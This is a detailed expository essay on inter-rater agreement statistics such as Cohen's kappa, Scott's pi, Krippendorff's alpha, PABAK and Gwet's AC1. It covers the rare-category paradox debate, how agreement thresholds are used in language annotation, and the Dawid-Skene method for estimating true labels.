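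The same holds for Fleiss's coefficient when no labels are missing. Zapf and colleagues compared it with alpha in 81 simulated scenarios, with 50 to 200 items and three to ten raters, and the true values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. When labels are missing, the gap can be larger, and alpha can be lower. *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) reports 0.761 for Fleiss's coefficient and 0.743 for alpha on the four-rater data. They differ mainly because Gwet's version of Fleiss's coefficient weights every item equally, whereas alpha gives the three disputed items, which have four labels each, more weight than a unanimous item with two.

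So for two raters with many items, anything true of pi is also true of alpha for practical purposes. In the four versions of the dialogue table, kappa rose from 0.341 to 0.400 as the disagreements became more one-sided, but alpha would be 0.344 in all four. Gwet adds that when expected agreement is high, alpha, like kappa, tends to be low even for raters who agree on most items.

### What alpha measures

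Krippendorff describes alpha as a way to tell how far researchers can trust data to "represent something worthy of analysis". He argues that researchers know the world only through somebody's observations of it, so they cannot check those observations against the world itself, only whether the data are reproducible. In this view, no observer has a better claim to the truth than another, and the best estimate of how common a category is comes from pooling everyone's labels. This is why the coincidence matrix leaves out who gave which label.

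People now apply alpha to language models for similar purposes. *Rating Roulette* (2025) is about how inconsistently models judge text, and alpha suits that question because the concern is whether a model would give the same rating again. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) compares human experts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 items in three groups. It notes that the overall alpha is not an average of the groups' alphas, because expected disagreement depends on how often each category occurs.

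The effect can be large. Suppose two raters guess at random but call 90% of the items from one source positive and 10% of the items from another. Within each source they agree 82% of the time, as often as chance predicts, and alpha is about 0. If a researcher combines equal numbers of items from the two sources, the raters still agree 82% of the time, but expected agreement falls to 50% and alpha rises to 0.64, even though the raters can only tell the two sources apart. The same raters may therefore get a different alpha on a different mix of items.

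Krippendorff's argument for pooling everyone's labels also depends on having no answer key. When one set of labels is known to be correct, it already shows how common each category is, and pooling it with a classifier's labels would mix the classifier's mistakes into those frequencies.

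## High agreement with a low coefficient: the dispute over rare categories, 1979 to 2008

By the late 1970s medical researchers were using kappa to check whether clinicians agreed on their diagnoses. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, objected that they defined kappa only by the steps for computing it, and proposed a definition for a whole population of patients. Statisticians can use this definition to show that kappa falls, often steeply, when the same clinicians, with the same skill, work where the disorder is rarer. Psychologists and psychiatrists called this the base rate problem, "base rate" being another term for prevalence.

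*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which kappa changes although agreement does not. Two rheumatologists judge whether disease has progressed on 46 radiographs, and in both versions of the example they agree on 38 (83%). Kappa is 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of the radiographs and about 0.45 when they see it in 80%.

### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in a pair of articles in 1990. The first is that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa if both put most items in the same category. The second is that, for the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters favor different categories than when they favor the same one.

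The following table illustrates the second paradox with made-up counts for 100 items. In each row, the raters agree on 60 items and the first rater calls 60 items positive.

| Both positive | Both negative | Only first rater positive | Only second rater positive | Second rater's positives | A_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 70 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

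The raters in the second row disagree widely about how common positives are, yet their kappa is twice as high. Kappa rose in the dialogue example for the same reason, as the disagreements became more one-sided. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that the effect is general.

The two raters' totals limit how high kappa can go, so one possible fix is to divide kappa by its maximum. Feinstein and Cicchetti found that this resolved neither paradox and seemed to make the second one worse. In the table, the raters in the first row could have agreed on at most 90 items and those in the second row on at most 70. Dividing each kappa by its maximum gives 0.17 and 0.58, which widens the gap between the rows from 0.13 to 0.42.

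The first paradox has caused more trouble, because so many of the things people look for are rare. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example with 125 people:

| | Rater B: + | Rater B: − | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: + | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: − | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The raters agree on 118 people, or 94.4%. Of their 250 labels, 243 are "+", a pooled share of 0.972. Under Scott's model the expected agreement is therefore

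A_e = 0.972² + 0.028² = 0.9456

and pi is (0.9440 − 0.9456) / (1 − 0.9456) = −0.029. Kappa is −0.023. Two raters who agreed on 94 people in every 100 have done slightly worse than chance.

Gwet considers this plainly wrong, since anyone looking at the table would expect these raters to be highly reliable. But the raters agreed only on "+". Rater A gave "−" to two people, and rater B gave it to five others. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 118.16 people on average.

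### Why kappa falls when positives are rare

The dependence on prevalence follows from a short calculation about two raters who both make mistakes. Suppose each item is truly positive or truly negative, and within each group the raters err independently, so a mistake by one does not change the probability of a mistake by the other.

Let p be the prevalence. Rater 1 flags a share f₁ of the true negatives, which is the false positive rate, or 1 minus specificity. Sensitivity exceeds this rate by Youden's J, so rater 1 flags a share f₁ + J₁ of the true positives. Over all items, rater 1's flag rate is

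q₁ = f₁ + p J₁

and rater 2's is q₂ = f₂ + p J₂. The probability that both flag an item is

p (f₁ + J₁)(f₂ + J₂) + (1 − p) f₁ f₂

If the two sets of flags had nothing to do with each other, that probability would be q₁q₂, or (f₁ + pJ₁)(f₂ + pJ₂). Multiplying out both expressions and subtracting leaves only p(1 − p) J₁ J₂. With the raters' totals fixed, every extra item that both flag goes with an extra item that both pass, so the agreement beyond chance is twice this amount:

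A_o − A_e = 2p(1 − p) J₁ J₂

The denominator of kappa, 1 − A_e, is the probability that two unrelated raters with these flag rates would disagree. One flags the item and the other doesn't, in either order. So

kappa = 2p(1 − p) J₁ J₂ / [q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)]

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the items are positive and 0.0099 when 1% are. As p approaches 0, the numerator also approaches 0, while the denominator approaches f₁(1 − f₂) + f₂(1 − f₁), the rate at which the raters disagree about negative items. If at least one rater marks some negative items as positive, that rate is above 0 and kappa goes to 0, no matter how many of the positive items the raters identify.

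At a prevalence of 50%, kappa equals J₁ × J₂ if at least one rater has equal sensitivity and specificity. Otherwise the two differ slightly. For example, if two raters each have 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, each has a J of 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, so J₁ × J₂ is 0.36, while their kappa is 0.375.

Two raters who each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (J = 0.8), and whose errors are independent, agree on 82% of items at any prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 when half the items are positive, 0.39 when a tenth are and 0.07 when a hundredth are. At 1% prevalence, 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and each rater flags 108 patients, of whom 9 are ill and 99 are healthy. Both raters flag the same 18 patients, compared with about 12 if each had chosen 108 at random. Their sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but most of their flags are now false alarms, and independent false alarms rarely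 fall on the same patient.

Gwet derives an equivalent equation under the assumption that each rater's sensitivity equals that rater's specificity. To get from one version to the other, write 1 − A_e as (A_o − A_e) + (1 − A_o) and divide everything by 2:

kappa = p(1 − p) J₁ J₂ / [p(1 − p) J₁ J₂ + (1 − A_o) / 2]

This form holds for any two raters who err independently. Under Gwet's assumption, A_o also does not depend on prevalence, as with the raters who always agree on 82% of items. Kappa then falls as the positives become rare, because the amount of disagreement stays fixed while the amount of real variation shrinks. Pi is even lower under the same assumption. At a prevalence of 0 or 100%, kappa is 0, and pi is negative unless the raters are equally accurate.

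Kappa can be high even when prevalence is low. If neither rater makes false positives, kappa's numerator and denominator shrink together, and kappa approaches the harmonic mean of the two sensitivities as the prevalence p approaches 0. Two clinicians who each spot 90% of the cases of a very rare disorder, and make no false positive diagnoses, have a kappa of about 0.90. *The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) cites a report by Shrout and colleagues that kappa can be large even when a trait is very rare. For a rare category, then, the false positive rate matters most, and a specificity that sounds high may be far too low for a high kappa. If one rater is never wrong, the same formula gives the kappa of a classifier scored against the truth.

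This calculation is weakest in assuming that errors are independent. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), an article about kappa in epidemiology, warns that errors in paired measurements may be related and that measurement quality may vary. Uebersax's *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* points out that critics who raise the base rate problem rely on a highly specific model of how clinicians decide. In Uebersax's own model, the chance of a positive diagnosis depends on how severe or noticeable the symptoms are, and the shape of that relationship greatly affects kappa.

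If a healthy patient has symptoms that resemble the disorder, both clinicians are likely to mistakenly diagnose it. These shared mistakes make them agree more often than the formula predicts, which raises their kappa. Two raters who make exactly the same mistakes have a kappa of 1 at any prevalence.

### Replacing kappa or adding to it

In 1985 Spitznagel and Helzer recommended an older measure of association, Yule's Y, for comparing studies in which a disorder is more or less common. Y is (√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1), where OR is the odds ratio, the product of the two agreement cells divided by the product of the two disagreement cells. But Y also falls as prevalence approaches 0 or 1, as Spitznagel and Helzer had shown. For the raters with 90% sensitivity and specificity, it drops from 0.64 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.14 at 1%. Critics soon objected that Y also tends to be large when the two kinds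 of disagreement are unequal.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a different solution in their second 1990 article: reporting agreement on positives and agreement on negatives separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both raters call positive, divided by the total number of positive labels they gave. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the other category. In Gwet's table, positive agreement is 236/243, or 97%, and negative agreement is 0/7. Reporting both explains the puzzle better than any single coefficient, because a reader sees at once that the raters never agreed on which items belonged in the smaller group.

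One difficulty with positive agreement is that its chance level varies. Two raters who each flag a share q of the items at random have a positive agreement of q on average, so 97% can be an excellent result or no better than chance. Positive agreement also depends on prevalence. For the raters with 90% sensitivity and specificity, it is 82% when half the patients are ill and 17% when 1% are. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, add that researchers often don't report several indices even when statisticians recommend it.

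### The prevalence-adjusted coefficient

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin took up both paradoxes in 1993. They summarized the imbalance in a table with two numbers. The prevalence index, PI, is the share of items that both raters call positive minus the share that both call negative. The bias index, BI, is the difference between the two shares of disagreements, those where only the first rater says "positive" and those where only the second does. Expected agreement under Cohen's model is then (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2, and with a little algebra

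kappa = (2A_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

This equation shows both paradoxes. Unless agreement is perfect, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa and a larger bias index raises it. In Gwet's table PI is 0.944 and BI is 0.024, so nearly all the loss in kappa comes from prevalence.

Setting both indices to 0 leaves 2A_o − 1, which Byrt and colleagues called the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). It is the kappa the raters would get if their agreements were split evenly between the two categories and their disagreements evenly between the two directions. In Gwet's table, this would mean 59 agreements on each category and 3.5 disagreements in each direction, giving a kappa of 0.888.

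PABAK is A_o rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a reader who knows that the raters agreed on 94.4% of people learns nothing more from 0.888. With two categories it is identical to S, the coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein, so raters who guess from the base rate also score high on it. Byrt and colleagues recommended publishing the two indices next to kappa, which seems more useful than the adjusted coefficient because the indices show what the adjustment removed.

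### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed a new model of chance. Whereas Cohen's and Scott's models allow every label to be a guess, Gwet's assumes that raters guess only when they don't know the answer and classify the other items correctly. Raters can therefore agree by chance only on items where at least one of them is guessing. Gwet treats a guess as the toss of a fair coin, so on those items the two raters agree half the time. Expected agreement is therefore half the probability that at least one rater guesses.

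That probability is unknown, so Gwet approximates it from the labels, taking a roughly even split between the two categories as a sign of much guessing and a very uneven split as a sign of little. With q as the pooled share of positive labels, the approximation is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0 or 1. Expected agreement is then 2q(1 − q). Gwet called the coefficient AC1, where AC stands for "agreement coefficient" and 1 for the first-order correction for chance.

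For the 125 people,

A_e = 2 × 0.972 × 0.028 = 0.054

and AC1 is (0.944 − 0.054) / (1 − 0.054) = 0.94, compared with −0.02 for kappa.

Gwet tested the coefficients in simulations where 95% of people had the trait. When each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, depending on the sample size, and AC1 was at most 0.8% below it. When one rater guessed 20% of the time, kappa was 56% to 60% below the true reliability and AC1 was at most about 2% below it.

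However, these simulations use Gwet's own definition of true reliability. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, find it unsurprising that AC1 comes closest to a target set within the framework that produced it. The choice of target matters a great deal. When both raters guess 5% of the time, Gwet's true reliability is 0.95, while kappa in a very large sample is 0.64. Out of 10,000 people, each rater would give the rarer label to about 725, and about 240 of those labels would be wrong. For someone using the labels to find the people without the trait, 0.64 is a better warning than 0.95.

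Vach and Gerke mainly object to the formula for AC1. If two unrelated raters each call a share q of the items positive, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Gwet subtracts this quantity as chance agreement, although Cohen or Scott would count it as expected disagreement. For the same observed agreement, AC1 rises and kappa falls as a category becomes rarer, and AC1 can be close to 1 for raters whose labels are unrelated. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* makes the related point that the expected agreement in AC1 can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the raters classify completely at random.

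The next table compares the coefficients on Gwet's case of 125 people and on cases where we know how the labels were produced. In the last case, from Vach and Gerke, two raters each call 90% of items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those totals.

| Case | A_o | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on the rarer category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwet's 125 people | 94.4% | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0% |
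| Random labels, 95% in one category | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Sensitivity and specificity 90%, prevalence 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| Sensitivity and specificity 90%, prevalence 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 17% |
| Lowest possible agreement, both raters 90% positive | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0% |

The raters in the second row never look at the items, yet they get a higher PABAK and AC1 than the competent raters in the fourth row. This is a serious defect in any measure meant to correct for chance. AC1 keeps the fourth pair's coefficient high, as Gwet intended, but it does the same for almost any pair whose labels mostly fall in one category.

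Shankar and Bangdiwala compared kappa, PABAK, AC1 and three other coefficients in 14 scenarios and recommended the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala had devised. B is the sum of the squared agreement cells divided by the sum of the products of the raters' totals. For Gwet's table it is 0.94. Much of the case for B is that it stays close to the observed agreement when that is high, but a researcher who wants such a number can report the observed agreement itself. Even the random raters in the table have a B of 0.90.

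### What raters do when they are unsure

Guggenmoos-Holzmann's analysis helps to explain why no replacement for kappa has ended the dispute. Suppose a clinician rates the same scans twice, is sure about some and guesses on the others, and we want to know the share the clinician is sure about. Kappa equals that share only if the guesses are positive as often as the sure ratings are, and PABAK equals it only if the clinician guesses positive half the time.

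In Guggenmoos-Holzmann's example, the clinician is sure about 70% of the scans and rates 20% of all scans as definitely positive. The clinician's consistency stays the same, but kappa changes with how the clinician guesses on the other 30%. If the guesses split between positive and negative in the same proportions as the sure ratings, kappa is 0.70, the correct value. If the guesses are coin tosses, kappa is 0.67, and if only one guess in six is positive, it is 0.78.

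A two-by-two table cannot show which kind of guessing took place, because it provides two independent numbers and the model has three unknowns. A third rating provides enough information. Guggenmoos-Holzmann analyzed 70 prostate biopsies that a pathologist had examined three times in random order. The unrestricted model, which assumes nothing about how the pathologist guessed, gave an estimated share of consistent judgments of 0.65, while the versions corresponding to kappa and to PABAK both gave 0.79. The estimate of 0.65 has a standard error of 0.20, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the kappa version fitted the data significantly worse than the unrestricted model. Both coefficients were probably too high here, so Gwet's general picture of kappa as an underestimate should be treated with caution.

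### The case for the low value

Artstein and Poesio accept that raters can agree on most items, and be right about most of them, while the coefficient stays low, but they think the low value is justified. Reliability includes the ability to tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, raters who assign it to every item will also agree and be mostly right. The only evidence that raters can distinguish the categories is then their agreement on the rare one, whether or not it is the category the researcher cares about.

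Artstein and Poesio support this with some algebra. Let δ (delta) be the share of items that both raters put in the rare category and ε (epsilon) half the share on which they disagree. If the raters use the categories equally often, each puts a share δ + ε in the rare one, and kappa and pi are both

δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

When δ and ε are small, the second fraction is small too, and the coefficient is approximately δ / (δ + ε). This is the share of the items one rater put in the rare category that the other rater also put there. If two raters both label 10 utterances out of 1,000 as requests and disagree about 20 others, 10 in each direction, their observed agreement is 98%, but the approximation gives a coefficient of 0.50 and the exact value is 0.49.

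For Gwet's 125 people, δ is 0 and ε is 3.5/125 = 0.028, so the first fraction is 0 and the second is 0.029, which gives a pi of −0.029. The apparent paradox arises because the raters never both rated the same person "−".

When the positive category is the rare one, the approximation δ / (δ + ε) is also Cicchetti and Feinstein's positive agreement. So the measure proposed by two of kappa's best-known critics is almost equal to kappa in this case. They disagree with kappa's defenders mainly about whether to also report agreement on the common category, which is close to 1.

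Krippendorff and Gwet later argued over a more extreme case. Two doctors each test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease, and each finds one case, but in different people. They agree on 998 people, yet the coefficients are just below 0. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes Krippendorff's reply that nobody should trust a doctor who treated patients on the basis of such a test, and that "the inference of zero is perfectly justifiable." Gwet answers that raters who agree on almost everything must get a high agreement coefficient, and that their ability to detect a rare trait is a separate question that needs a different study. Gwet also reverses the example, so that nearly everyone is ill and each doctor finds one healthy person. The coefficients are just as low, which Gwet takes as proof that they have little to do with the quality of the test.

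The reversed example does not seem to help Gwet, because doctors who cannot agree on who is healthy have the same problem as doctors who cannot agree on who is ill. But Krippendorff's "totally unreliable" is too strong for a result that depends on two labels. Kappa would have been 1 if both doctors had flagged the same person, and 0.67 if the second doctor had flagged that person and one other. A sample with one or two rare cases provides almost no evidence either way.

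Krippendorff's advice on sampling addresses this problem. According to Artstein and Poesio, he recommends a reliability sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. The "−" category has a pooled share of 2.8% among Gwet's 125 people, so chance agreements on it occur at a rate of 0.028², and five of them would require about 6,400 people. Few studies could include that many, but a researcher could at least conclude that 125 people were too few to measure agreement on the rare category, and not treat −0.03 or 0.94 as a finding about the raters.

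Another defence of kappa is based on how researchers use the labels. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* relates kappa to how much an odds ratio weakens when measurement errors misclassify some subjects. Suppose 50% of healthy people and 67% of patients were exposed to a chemical, for an odds ratio of 2. Measuring exposure with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would reduce it to about 1.7. If instead 1% of healthy people and 2% of patients were exposed, the true odds ratio would again be about 2, but the same measurement would reduce it to about 1.08, and most studies would miss the effect. For two such measurements with independent errors, kappa among the healthy people would be 0.64 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. Raw agreement would be 82% in both cases, even though the odds ratio weakens much more in the second.

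Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter, and Vach and Gerke repeat that critics have exaggerated the problem. In their view, any reasonable measure has to depend on both the agreement rate and the prevalence. They reason that 80% agreement is respectable when positives and negatives are balanced, but is the lowest possible when both raters call 90% of the items positive.

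This is a good defence of kappa as a description of a particular set of labels, but it gives no reason to treat kappa as a measure of the raters' skill. Two raters with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity have a kappa of 0.16 when half the patients are ill. The raters with 90% sensitivity and specificity have a kappa of 0.07 when 1% are ill. The first pair has the higher kappa, but each of its raters makes mistakes three times as often.

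## Agreement and correctness in language annotation, from 1996

Computational linguists began using kappa in the 1990s, more than a decade after medical researchers began arguing about it. Their programs learn to process language from labeled text. To build one that recognizes requests in conversation, researchers have people mark the requests in a set of transcripts, train the program on most of the transcripts and test it on the rest. If the marks are wrong, the program learns the errors and the test doesn't reveal them.

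### Carletta's proposal

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, compared four ways researchers measured agreement among annotators, the field's name for raters. Two were percentages of matching labels. In a study of the boundaries between conversational moves, researchers divided the number of boundaries that both annotators marked by the number that at least one marked. In another study, seven people marked where a story moved to a new segment, and researchers counted how often each one sided with the majority. The four figures were not comparable with one another, and none allowed for chance. The majority measure was especially inflated because at least four of seven people are always in the majority on a yes-or-no question, so seven people marking at random would score 57% or more.

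Carletta proposed that everyone use kappa, as content analysts already did. The version Carletta recommended came from a statistics textbook by Siegel and Castellan and was really Fleiss's coefficient, so the "kappa" that became standard in computational linguistics was a form of pi. In 2021 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper its Test-of-Time Award.

Carletta warned that kappas are comparable only if they are computed over similar units. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 boundaries in a passage and match on 8. If the researcher treats the passage's 20 clause endings as the items, kappa is 0.60. If the researcher uses all 200 word endings instead, the extra 180 places that neither annotator marked raise kappa to 0.79. The older ratio, the number of boundaries both marked divided by the number either marked, is 8/12 in both cases. Carletta thought researchers might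 still prefer it when there was no obvious unit.

Carletta argued that subjective labeling has no real experts, and that comparing a novice with the person who wrote the instructions mainly shows how well the instructions convey what that person meant. But a researcher may sometimes want to treat one person's labels as the standard, for example to check a cheap method against a better, more expensive one. Carletta recommended kappa for this too, counting only agreement with the expert. Cohen, however, had described kappa for situations in which nobody has the correct answers.

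### How the cut-offs became a rule

Carletta's paper also gave readers Krippendorff's 1980 guide to interpreting the result. Krippendorff had written that content analysts generally regarded values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. The reasoning came from studies that relate one coded variable to another, such as a newspaper's topic and its tone, where errors from unreliable coding hide the relationship. Krippendorff added that the right level depends entirely on how the researcher intends to use the labels, and Carletta repeated this caveat.

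Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, complained that the field had adopted Krippendorff's scale "without question". Many medical researchers used a more lenient scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which calls values from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate agreement, from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial and above 0.8 almost perfect. A kappa of 0.65 is substantial on that scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion on Krippendorff's. Krippendorff later raised his own standard. Artstein and Poesio quote a 2004 edition of his textbook in which he calls 0.8 "a pretty low standard" and treats it as the minimum for serious purposes.

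Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that labels were of reasonable quality only when the agreement coefficient was above 0.8, and they suggest 0.8 if a field must have a threshold. But they doubt that one number suits every purpose, and note that researchers studying discourse have built useful collections with values of about 0.7. They do not think journals should require a particular value.

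An overall value can also be high because the data mix different kinds of items, as with the raters who could only tell two sources apart. In a real case from Artstein's *Inter-annotator Agreement* (2017), four people rated, from 1 to 5, how coherently a computer character answered questions. Alpha was 0.786 overall, just under the cut-off. It was 0.794 for replies in which the character tried to answer, but only 0.097 for those in which it changed the subject, which made up about half the data. The annotators could tell an evasive reply from a good answer, but their ratings of the evasive replies were close to random.

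Whether a study reaches the 0.67 threshold can also depend on the choice of coefficient. In an example from Di Eugenio and Glass, two annotators label 150 uses of "okay" as accepting a proposal or merely acknowledging it. They agree on 125, and in all 25 disagreements the first annotator chooses "accept" and the second "acknowledge". Cohen's kappa is 0.672 and Siegel and Castellan's version is 0.663.

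### Reproducibility and trustworthiness

Di Eugenio and Glass preferred Cohen's kappa for dialogue work. They argued that dialogue annotators use labels in different proportions, so a model of chance that gives everyone the same proportions does not fit. They also considered the differences between annotators useful for improving the instructions. Because Cohen's kappa rises when annotators favor different labels, they recommended reporting it together with Siegel and Castellan's version and PABAK.

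Artstein and Poesio reply that pi does not require annotators to have similar habits. It estimates how often any two annotators would agree by chance, while kappa estimates this for the two who did the work. Language projects usually need the estimate for any two annotators, because several people label a small sample to test the instructions and then one person labels each remaining text. The researcher wants to know whether somebody else would have produced the same labels, and different habits can prevent that as much as carelessness can. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for this purpose.

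Artstein and Poesio think that kappa bears on how far to trust the labels on which annotators agree. An optimistic stock analyst who tends to say "buy" and a pessimistic one who tends to say "sell" will often disagree, so their advice is not very reproducible. But when the pessimist also says "buy", the stock is probably a good one. They think this is why kappa gives such a pair a higher value than pi does.

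The argument about trust is right, but kappa measures it poorly, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose half of all stocks are good. The optimist recommends 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, and the pessimist recommends 60% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. A neutral analyst recommends 77.5% of the good ones and 22.5% of the bad ones. Each analyst is then right about 77.5% of stocks. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, the results are:

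| Pair of analysts | Stocks they agree on | Pi | Kappa | Share of the agreed advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimists | 71% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 89% |
| Two neutral analysts | 65% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Optimist and pessimist | 59% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 97% |

Kappa is higher than pi for the optimist and the pessimist, but it is still lower for them than for any other pair. Yet the advice they agree on is the most likely to be right. Two optimists get the highest coefficient because they make similar mistakes.

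In practice, the choice between the two coefficients matters less as more people label the same items. In a study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a version that uses each person's own label frequencies, and the values never differed beyond the third decimal place.

### Agreement as evidence that labels are correct

Artstein calls reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for correctness, because labels from an inconsistent process cannot all be correct. This is true of perfect reliability and perfect correctness, but it doesn't imply that labels below a reliability cut-off are poor or that labels above it are good.

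If two raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, and the two classes are equally common, they agree on 82% of items: they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Their kappa is 0.64, so a researcher who applied the cut-offs would discard their labels. Each rater would have to be right about 91% of the time for kappa to reach 0.67, and about 95% of the time for it to reach 0.8.

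If the two annotators made exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because both misread the same instruction, kappa would be 1, though one label in ten would be wrong. The independent annotators give better evidence, because the labels they agree on are right in 81 cases out of 82. If the two annotators never made a mistake on the same item, they would agree on only 80% of items and kappa would be 0.60, but every label they agreed on would be right.

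Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. They note that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree 100% of the time. Honest annotators can also make the same errors. One of the two researchers had helped label names in news text, and the annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

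The number of categories matters too. According to Lehner (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, if every rater is right with probability a and spreads the errors evenly over the other N − 1 categories, two raters agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)² / (N − 1)

With ten equally common categories, annotators who are right 90% of the time agree on 81.1% of items, slightly less than with two categories. But chance agreement is only 10%, so kappa is 0.79, compared with 0.64 for two categories at the same accuracy.

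Lehner also proves that higher expected agreement guarantees higher expected accuracy only if all raters are equally accurate, all items are equally difficult and all wrong answers are equally likely. Without these conditions, one can always find two groups of raters in which the less accurate group agrees more. Lehner finds it hard to imagine a real project that meets these conditions.

### Training programs on imperfect labels

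Carletta later tested the cut-off that the 1996 paper had made popular. Krippendorff had in mind researchers who look for a relationship between coded variables, while computational linguists mostly use labels to train and test programs. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated this use so that they would know both the true labels and the annotators' versions.

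The researchers generated 3,000 items, each with one feature that took five values and a true label from a set of five. The labels were about equally common, with shares between 17% and 25%. They varied how strongly the feature predicted the label, using eight levels. Then they corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the annotator's labels and tested it twice on the other 1,000 items, once against the annotator's labels, which is the only test possible in a real project, and once against the true labels.

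When the annotator's mistakes were random, the network agreed more with the true labels than with the annotator's. It learned the real relationship even at very low values of kappa, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. When the network was right and the annotator was wrong, the usual test against the annotator's labels counted the network's answer as a mistake.

The results were very different when the annotator overused one label, the least common of the five. At lower values of kappa, the network scored higher against the annotator's labels than against the truth, because it had learned to overuse that label too. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, this happened below a kappa of about 0.55. When the relationship between feature and label was moderate or strong, it happened at values the field considered tolerable, and with a weak relationship it could happen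 above 0.8.

To see why a weak relationship is the worst case, suppose an annotator gives a label to 40% of items when only 17% deserve it. A program that has learned only to give every item that label will be right 40% of the time according to the annotator, but 17% of the time in fact. Reidsma and Carletta consider this sort of error realistic. A conversation may contain many instances of "yeah", and an annotator may habitually mark them as agreement when the speaker is only showing that they are listening.

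They suggest looking for patterns in the disagreements. A researcher can take only the items on which two annotators differ and test whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. An association suggests a habit that a program could learn, but finding no association doesn't prove that there is no such habit. The test doesn't work with two categories, because annotators who disagree then always have opposite labels.

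Artstein and Poesio accept that the coefficients don't show whether labels are suitable for machine learning, but they answer that reliability studies are meant to find out whether the labels capture something observable. A program may learn a meaningless pattern in the annotators' labels perfectly well, and they think acceptable agreement is a minimum requirement for believing that the pattern means something. Artstein later added that Reidsma and Carletta used only artificial errors, so they showed that reliability and successful learning don't have to go together, but not that this has happened in a real project.

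Both replies are fair, but neither shows that meeting the cut-off guarantees correct labels. Annotators can overuse a label, and so mislabel items, even when kappa is above 0.8. A reliability study can expose confusing instructions, but a coefficient alone does not show which labels are wrong.

### Estimating the true labels

One way to get that information is to estimate the annotators' error rates and the true labels together. Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this in 1979, to reconcile the histories that several doctors had taken from the same patients. Their model assumes that every item has one true category and that each annotator has a personal set of error rates. An annotator might recognize 95% of requests, for example, but also mistake 20% of statements for requests. The researcher knows neither the categories nor the rates and works them out in turn:

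1. Guess each item's category, for instance by taking the most common label.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how common each category is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item belongs to each category, given the labels it received.
4. Recalculate the rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

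Passonneau and Carpenter illustrate the third step with three annotators and two categories. Category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Two annotators label an item 1 and the third labels it 2, so a majority vote would choose 1. The table shows how often each annotator gives their chosen label to items that really belong to each category.

| | Label given | How often, if the item is really 1 | How often, if the item is really 2 |
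|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Annotator B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Annotator C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the share of items in category 1 by the three probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2 the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the item belongs to category 2 is therefore 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%. Category 2 is more likely because A and B often label a 2 as a 1, C rarely labels a 1 as a 2, and more items belong to category 2.

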